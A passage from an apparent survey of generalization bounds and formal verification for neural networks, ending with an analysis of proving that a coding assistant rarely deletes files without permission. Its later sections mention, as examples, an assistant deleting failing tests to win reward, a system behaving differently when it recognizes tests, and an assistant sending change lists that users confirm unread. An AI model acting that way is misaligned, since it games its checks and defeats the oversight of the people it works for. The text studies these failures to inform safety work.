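A natural choice is P(h) = 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of h's description in some fixed code, which gives a compression bound. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no description is the beginning of another, because otherwise the shares could add up to more than 1. In MLCert's experiment, if enough of the 2-bit weights were zero for a sparse code to describe the network in 5,000 bits, the margin would fall from 15.2 points to 8.5. Bagnall and Stewart suggested a code of this kind.

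The random-label experiment does not rule out useful bounds of this kind. A network that reproduces 50,000 random ten-way labels must encode them, so for nearly all choices of labels its description takes about 166,000 bits. With 50,000 examples, the bound then allows a gap of 1.07, which is uninformative because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. A network in the same class that learned a short rule can have a short description, and therefore a small bound on the gap.

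PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to networks with random weights. Let P be a distribution over weights that is fixed before seeing the data, and let Q be another, chosen afterwards. With probability 1 − δ over the n examples, the average true error of a network drawn from Q exceeds its average training error by at most

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on gradients. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, centred on the starting weights w₀ and the trained weights w, then KL = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). A weight that moves by one σ adds only 0.5 to the numerator, whereas a 16-bit weight in MLCert adds 11. The drawback is that the guarantee is for a network whose weights are redrawn at random, not for the trained network itself.

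Dziugaite and Roy used such a bound in 2017 to get an informative guarantee for a noisy three-layer network on MNIST. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that most of the informative bounds since then also apply to an altered network rather than the trained network itself. For example, one bound for the language model LLaMA 2 applies to a version reduced to 2 bits per weight.

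P may depend on data that the bound doesn't reuse, so people often train on part of the data, centre P on the result and compute the bound from the rest. This shrinks the KL term, sometimes to almost zero, in which case little learning happens after the first stage. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) acknowledges that on CIFAR-10 the method becomes equivalent to an ordinary train-test split, but more complicated. It also describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds as significantly weaker than estimates from such a split.

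### Bounds for language models

A bound over whole documents requires compressing a language model by a factor of more than 100, which Finzi and colleagues say severely degrades it. Their own token-level bound uses the average loss at each position when the preceding text is held fixed and the next token is drawn afresh from the true distribution. The tokens needn't be independent, because the proof adds up the differences between the actual and average loss one token at a time.

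With 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the description takes only 0.15 bits per token. Finzi and colleagues estimate the resulting gap at about 1.8 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. The training loss is around 2 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens. Adding 1.8 nats raises that number to about 45, which is loose but still informative for a vocabulary of 50,000. The guarantee applies to a compressed and slightly smoothed model, and only to new tokens after the training texts, not to wholly new documents.

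Fine-tuning can reduce the number of bits a bound has to count, because if the original model is fixed in advance, the description has to cover only the change to it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on problems whose answers a program can check. They restrict the change to 3,984 numbers with five possible values each, which takes at most 9,251 bits plus a small list of the values. With 456,285 mathematics problems, a description of that length gives a penalty of 8.4 points, close to the 7 to 8 points they report. Describing all 4 billion weights at 16 bits each would give a bound of about 220 on a gap that cannot exceed 1.

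A model restricted to so few numbers learns poorly by trial and error, so Zhu and colleagues first train a much less restricted teacher model and then train the small model to imitate it. Using a teacher doesn't loosen the bound, because the bound depends only on the small model's final description.

The model samples its words at random, so its accuracy is an average over both problems and answers. Zhu and colleagues separate these two sources of randomness by adding an independent random number to each candidate token's score and choosing the token with the highest total, which reproduces the model's usual probabilities exactly. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem and of random numbers drawn in advance, much as in Certigrad's reparameterization. They test 4,096 of the problems with 64 answers each, which adds about two points to the penalty.

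In four domains, from mathematics to database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the small model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The argument requires the original model to be independent of the training problems. These came from published datasets, so the model may well have seen some of them, and the bound doesn't account for that.

### Borrowing a guarantee from a simpler network

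Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify a network without altering it. They use the same idea as the reply by Negrea and colleagues, but with measurements. Let f be the network of interest and h a surrogate that has a good bound of its own. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

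Estimating the last term takes new inputs but no labels, because it only requires comparing two answers. Each comparison is like a coin toss, and the exact binomial formula gives an upper limit. Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of surrogate for a small image network on MNIST and a larger one, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. These are the limits on the original networks' error, with 99% confidence:

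| Source of the bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Than and Phan's bound, no surrogate | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| bound from the size of the weights, no surrogate | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| *measured test error* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

The best surrogate is also the simplest. It is trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest. The images set aside for measuring disagreement, about 10,000 in each case, did have labels, and using them as an ordinary test set for f would have given error limits of about 0.7% and 6.4%. The method therefore makes sense only where new inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

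The guarantee for f is also always weaker than the one for h, even if f is the better network. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate h has a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%. Since f errs on only 5.84% of images, the two must disagree on at least 9% of them. No refinement of the method could therefore bring the bound on f below about 24% with this surrogate.

For language models classifying product reviews, the proved upper bound on the loss was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, on a loss that can't exceed 0.18. The measured losses were 0.012 and 0.010. For 4-bit versions of both models, the disagreement term alone showed that compression had raised the error by at most about two percentage points, but it didn't bound the error of either version.

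### Which of these proofs a computer has checked

Of the numbers above, only MLCert's come from a machine-checked theorem. Zhu and colleagues, Finzi and colleagues, and Bazinet and colleagues proved their theorems on paper.

Some of the general mathematics exists in Lean. *FormalSLT* includes PAC-Bayes inequalities. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* has a Lean proof of a theorem about learners that can rebuild their function from a few of the training examples. The theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, and it encloses bad events, which may not be measurable, in measurable ones. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) formalizes results about another approach, measuring how much a trained model reveals about which examples it was trained on. Its appendix lists where the Lean statements differ from the paper's. In one case,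 the paper's proof constructs a version of SGD as the learner, while the Lean theorem states only that a suitable learner exists.

The theorem by Zhu and colleagues looks easy to formalize next. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound with unequal shares, and MLCert already has the version with equal shares. A formal proof wouldn't need to define the 4-billion-weight model. It could treat the model as an unknown function of the description, the problem and the random numbers, just as MLCert treats TensorFlow as an unknown function of the training set. But that function must stay the same from run to run, and a GPU that adds numbers in a varying order doesn't guarantee this.

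### Certifying a measurement instead

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, consider existing bounds too loose for practical use and propose certifying directional sharpness instead. Sharpness is how much the loss rises after a small change to the weights in the worst direction. Networks with low sharpness tend to do better on new data, but a single measurement at the final weights can mislead. Tan and colleagues run five or ten further steps of sharpness-aware minimization on a trained network, using small batches of training data, and record the sharpness at each step. Directional sharpness measures how much these values fluctuate relative to the loss.

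Across 1,152 image networks, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the gap between test loss and training loss, compared with 0.64 for the best established sharpness measure. It also revealed faults that did not show up in accuracy on clean test images. In one comparison, a network with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave) had about 16 times the directional sharpness of a normal network with the same accuracy.

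A company could prove the value to outsiders with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would show the value was computed correctly while keeping the training data secret. Tan and colleagues estimate that such a proof would take 89 minutes for a network called VGG-11, while proving the entire training run would take more than 13 years. They extrapolated both times from another system's published performance figures.

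The cryptography makes it practically impossible to pass off a false value, with an error of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. No theorem limits how often a network with a low value has a high true error, and Tan and colleagues state that their certificate isn't meant to prove a link between the two. Their theorems relate the metric to how stable the loss is during the extra steps, under assumptions about the network's smoothness and its noise. Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't show whether the best network on the list is wrong 5% of the time or 50%. To decide which values are acceptable, a verifier would have to measure networks of known quality on the same kind of task, and determining that quality normally requires a test set.

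## What would have to be formal before AI behaviour could be specified

Accuracy and loss are averages over single answers, but many requirements for an AI system concern what it does over a whole session. Take this one: a coding assistant deletes a user's files without permission in at most one session in a million. In outline, a Lean statement of it might look like this:

```lean
def session (w) (user) (machine) : Nat → Dist History
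  | 0     => start
  | n + 1 => do
      h ← session w user machine n
      a ← assistant w h
      r ← machine h a
      u ← user h a r
      ret (h.add a r u)

theorem rarely_deletes :
  session w user machine 200
    {h | ∃ f, deleted f h ∧ ¬ permitted f h} ≤ 1 / 1000000
```

`session` is a random program like the one in the stump proof. At each step the assistant, whose weights are `w`, reads the history `h` and produces a message or command `a`. The computer returns `r`, the user replies with `u` (possibly nothing), and the program adds all three to the history. The theorem states that after 200 steps, the probability that some file `f` has disappeared without permission is at most one in a million.

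Every name in the statement needs a definition. A proof that starts from how the weights arose also needs a link from training to `w`:

| Part | Formal now | On paper only | Nobody has |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights and sampling code (`assistant`) | attention, 32-bit arithmetic, random programs | sampling as a fixed function of random numbers | a practical way to prove such a theorem for billions of weights |
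| interaction (`session`, `machine`) | random processes with finitely many steps | error bounds for imperfect models of the world | a model of everything the assistant can affect |
| tasks and people (`start`, `user`) | theorems for an arbitrary distribution | bounds for a change of distribution | a description of real users |
| forbidden act (`deleted`, `permitted`) | temporal logic | proposed definitions of harm and causation | a definition of permission in ordinary language |
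| training | gradients, convergence to small gradients, finite-class bounds | compression bounds for language models | a theorem that training makes forbidden acts rare |

Formalization can move an entry from the third column to the second, but it can't supply the entries in the last column. An AI prover might one day find a theorem about training, but some entries in that column aren't theorems. A description of real users depends on facts about the world, and a definition of permission requires people to agree on what the word means.

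### Defining the parts

Formalising most of `assistant` needs only more work of the kind that TorchLean has begun, but proving something about it is much harder. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a model with a few billion weights is already far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

The interaction is easy to write down, but errors build up over its steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states that if a model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For this bound to guarantee at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure over 200 steps, ε can be at most about one in 200 million.

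If the assistant can affect only one computer, people can define `machine` completely, because a file system is software. Internet access makes this much harder. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines a program whose harmless-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere. To rule that out, the definition would have to include the code of every server the program might reach.

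For `start` and `user`, it is hard to know which inputs will occur. Cordeiro and colleagues note that even image networks usually lack a precise mathematical definition of the inputs they will meet in operation. People therefore tend to specify small regions around the training examples. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that such regions covered none of the test images of handwritten digits. A test image can be further from the nearest training image than an altered image that fools the network is, so a region large enough to include the test image would also include the altered one.

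Geng and colleagues propose specifying activation patterns instead. An activation pattern lists neurons that are on, or off, for most training images of a digit. A verified pattern covered up to 84% of the test images. But the patterns come from the network, so they don't define which images show a zero. With one setting, 967 of the 980 test images of a zero matched the pattern for zero, and so did 20 images of other digits.

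A forbidden act can be simple to define when inputs and outputs are measurements. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, which takes five measurements and chooses one of five instructions. One of its properties is that it doesn't output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property can be written as limits on the five measurements and a condition on the output.

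The predicate `deleted` is harder but manageable. It has to cover overwriting a file with nothing, and perhaps moving it to a folder that the computer empties overnight. `permitted` is harder still, because it depends on what people mean. A user who writes "clean up this project" may or may not be permitting the deletion of old logs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications written in logic that use a neural network to interpret such concepts. The theorem would then bound how often files are deleted when the network classifies the deletion as forbidden, and someone would still have to show that those classifications are correct.

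### When deployment differs from the tests

The generalization bounds in the earlier sections assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how this assumption can fail. A self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely, but once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that powerful AI systems will create situations nobody has seen before.

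Shai Ben-David and five colleagues published a bound for this problem in 2010. Let S be the distribution of the test data and T the distribution in deployment, and let h be a function from a class H that labels inputs 0 or 1. Then

error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + Δ + λ.

Any two functions in H disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T. Δ is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of functions in H. λ is the smallest total error, on S plus on T, that any single function in H achieves.

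The proof is short. Let g be the function that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on an input from T, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree on T at most Δ more often than on S, and whenever they disagree on S, one of them is wrong. Adding these errors gives the bound.

Estimating Δ takes only unlabelled inputs from both distributions, but λ depends on the correct labels in deployment, so nobody can test it in advance. Suppose the functions in H predict whether a command is safe. The command `tidy` used to remove only temporary files, but after an update it also empties the user's downloads folder. If people type the same commands as before, Δ is zero. But if 1% of those commands are `tidy`, every function in H is wrong about them either before or after the update, so λ is at least 1%, which is 10,000 times the error rate in the requirement.

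Formalizing this theorem looks easy, but it wouldn't establish the value of λ. Rare, unexpected situations can also break the one-in-a-million requirement. If one session in 10,000 involves a new tool, and the assistant always deletes something in those sessions, the failure rate is 100 times the limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which a system recognizes tests by some feature they share and behaves differently during them. More tests with that feature wouldn't reveal the problem.

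### How many sessions show one in a million?

If the test sessions match deployment and are independent, the decision-stump formula with ε = 0.000001 and δ = 0.05 gives 2,995,731 as the number of sessions without a violation needed to support the requirement with 95% confidence. If one session had a violation, the same confidence would require about 4.7 million sessions in total.

If each session takes ten minutes, 1,000 computers could run three million sessions in three weeks. Making the sessions independent would be harder, because three million sessions on the same thousand projects reveal little about other projects.

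Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion sessions for the same conclusion, because the number of sessions it needs grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. It allows for outcomes that vary as much as coin tosses, whereas a rare event hardly varies. A library that contains only bounds of Hoeffding's type lacks the better bound, which is just as easy to prove.

Using training sessions instead of separate tests costs more. For a finite class and a function with no errors on the sample, the union bound gives

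n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a class as large as the one in the last section, where 9,251 bits describe the change to a language model, this comes to 6.4 billion sessions without a violation.

### Low loss does not mean good behaviour

Language models first learn to predict text, and a low prediction loss implies a limit on how often they perform rare acts. Suppose forbidden deletions never occur in the sessions a model learns to predict, and the model's average loss per session is within κ nats of the lowest possible value. Then the model produces a forbidden deletion in a session with probability at most κ.

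The extra loss equals the KL divergence between the true distribution of sessions and the model's. Grouping sessions by whether they contain a forbidden deletion can't increase this divergence. If such sessions have probability zero under the true distribution and q under the model, the divergence between the grouped distributions is −ln(1 − q), which is at least q. The extra loss is therefore also at least q.

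To guarantee a probability of one in a million this way, κ must be a millionth of a nat. A 1,000-token session with a loss of 2 nats per token has a total loss of 2,000 nats, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss nearly that accurately. A model that deletes files in one session in 10,000 might have a loss only 0.0001 nats higher than one that never does, a difference of one part in 20 million. The theorem is correct and probably easy to formalize, but nobody can show that a real model meets its condition.

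Later stages of training often reward results, such as code that passes all its tests. An assistant can sometimes get that reward by deleting the failing tests. Dalrymple and colleagues connect such cases with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They add that learning the reward from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different rewards. If a loophole such as deleting tests gives the highest reward, a proof that training converges to the highest reward would also prove that training finds the loophole.

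### Putting a specification into the loss

*Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier and Whyte, 2022) used Isabelle to turn a formal specification into part of the training loss. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the system for tensors, which made it at least ten times faster.

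The specifications are formulas about a trace, a list of measurements at successive times. □A means that A holds at every remaining step, and ◇A means that it holds at some remaining step. A U B means that A holds until B does, or to the end if B never does. For a single file, the requirement on deletion could be

(the file exists) U (the user has permitted its deletion).

Each formula gets a loss. For a ≤ b, it is the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero if a doesn't exceed b. "And" becomes a maximum and "or" a minimum, so the loss of □A is the largest loss of A at any step. Because a maximum isn't differentiable everywhere, training uses a smooth version,

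max_γ(a, b) = γ · ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)),

which approaches the ordinary maximum as γ goes to zero. Isabelle has checked two main theorems:

- the loss tends to zero as γ does if and only if the trace satisfies the formula
- for every γ > 0, a second function gives the correct derivative of the loss.

Isabelle then generates code for both functions, which PyTorch calls during training. The generated code uses floating-point numbers, so the theorems don't strictly apply to it, but it still avoids many mistakes that people make when writing code by hand. Chevallier and Whyte found that the code for an earlier paper by Innes and Ramamoorthy defined ≠ differently from the paper itself and left out the loss for U.

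These theorems guarantee that the loss measures the formula, but not that a trained network satisfies it. In one experiment, a network learned to imitate a path of 100 points while avoiding a disc of radius 0.1, with γ = 0.005. Training with the constraint gave a constraint loss of 0.0239, compared with 0.0789 without it. Because of the smoothing, even a path far outside the disc has a loss of 0.005 · ln 101, or 0.0231. If one of its points were 0.005 inside the disc, the loss would be 0.0232, so at this γ the loss hardly distinguishes a path that satisfies the formula from one that doesn't.

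In two other tests, the trained path slightly violated its constraint because the network was also trained to imitate the original path. In one of them, quadrupling the constraint's weight kept the path out of the disc. One can evaluate the formula exactly on a finished path, but the result applies only to that path.

A path can also satisfy the formula without doing what people wanted. Chevallier and colleagues describe a path that sped up and crossed the disc in a single time step. None of its recorded points was inside the disc, so it satisfied "always stay outside". They added limits on speed and acceleration, and the path then went around the disc in a wide arc. But the speed limit of 0.15 per step still allows a straight step to cut through the disc, passing within 0.066 of its centre. Requiring every recorded point to be at least 0.125 from the centre would prevent this, but someone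 has to notice the problem first.

A useful gradient is also harder to get for a coding assistant. The points of a path move smoothly when the weights change, but a command either deletes a file or doesn't, and changing the weights changes only the probability that the assistant issues it. Training would need gradients of the loss averaged over random commands, which is the kind of problem Certigrad addresses.

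### Proofs about the finished network

Someone who wants a guarantee for one network may not need a theory of training at all. A theorem about its final weights holds however they arose, and the proof doesn't have to cover every other network that training might have produced. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove theorems of this form:

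the average score of network M on the distribution D is at least b.

Each proof has two parts: a program C that computes a number from the weights, and an argument that, for any weights, this number is at most the network's true average score. Running C on M gives b.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest proof of a model's accuracy requires running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer. To find shorter proofs, they used mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a network's weights to work out the algorithm it has learned.

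These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. With the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 therefore gets about 53% of the attention, and the three 49s share the rest. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write programs that check far fewer cases:

| Type of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
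|---|---|---|
| try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| try inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The guarantee weakens because no explanation accounts for every detail of the weights, and a proof must cover the worst case for the rest. The unexplained parts may nearly cancel in practice, but their worst cases add up across components. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle. The proof with 2²⁵ operations guarantees at most 46,900 errors per million inputs, while the networks actually make about 800.

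*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the same method. The paper recommends compact proofs as a test of interpretability research, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

For the coding assistant, this approach would remove only the link from training. The theorem would still need a distribution D and a formal score. Gross and colleagues assign every list of four numbers the same probability under D, but no comparable distribution exists for users' requests.

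One could also replace the network with code that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a system that extracts a network's algorithm as Python code. In a toy example, the network had learned addition, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that this idea has limits, since a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognize their own mother.

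### Is a guarantee about the world possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three components: a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification; and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound. In the deletion theorem, `machine`, `start` and `user` make up the world model, and the specification is that forbidden deletions have probability at most one in a million.

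The best argument made by advocates of formal verification is that tests can miss failures, especially when someone is looking for them. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Advocates also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

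Critics reply that a proof about symbols does not rule out harm in the world. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software would run without internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson also asks how anyone could specify that a chatbot never misinforms, when a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world.

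Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, adds that a model can be useful without being exact. It might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which is enough if the system is safe at every lower temperature. A monitor can then switch to a simpler backup system if a reading goes above 50. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks this, which answers a commenter's objection on the same post that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

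Applied to users, this idea means considering every possible message instead of describing which ones are likely. The deletion theorem would then be stated for every user, so it would no longer need the unknown distribution of users. The new statement is probably false for a language model alone, because a single cleverly written message that causes forbidden deletions too often would refute it.

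Steve Omohundro, replying to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that people should design systems so that their safety is provable. Suppose the assistant can't change existing files itself and can only send a list of changes to a small program, which shows the list to the user and carries it out after the user clicks "confirm". If "permitted" means that the user confirmed the list, people could prove that this program never deletes a file without permission, whatever the assistant or the user writes. The proof wouldn't involve the weights or the training, and the limit on the probability of deletion without permission would be zero instead of one in a million.

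The weak point is now the user's click to confirm, because an assistant rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to send long lists that people confirm without reading, another case of Goodhart's law. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a model that safely covers human psychology, or a specification that an AI system won't exploit human psychology. The post itself says the approach doesn't look promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. It suggests power grids and supply chains instead, which people understand well enough to model.

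Where people can't write a world model by hand, an AI system might learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that researchers can analyse formally, and cites work in which the simplified model's error can be measured. But Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. Measuring the error also requires comparing the model with the world, and to show that it goes wrong in fewer than one session in a million, researchers would again need about three million independent sessions from the situations in which people will use the assistant.
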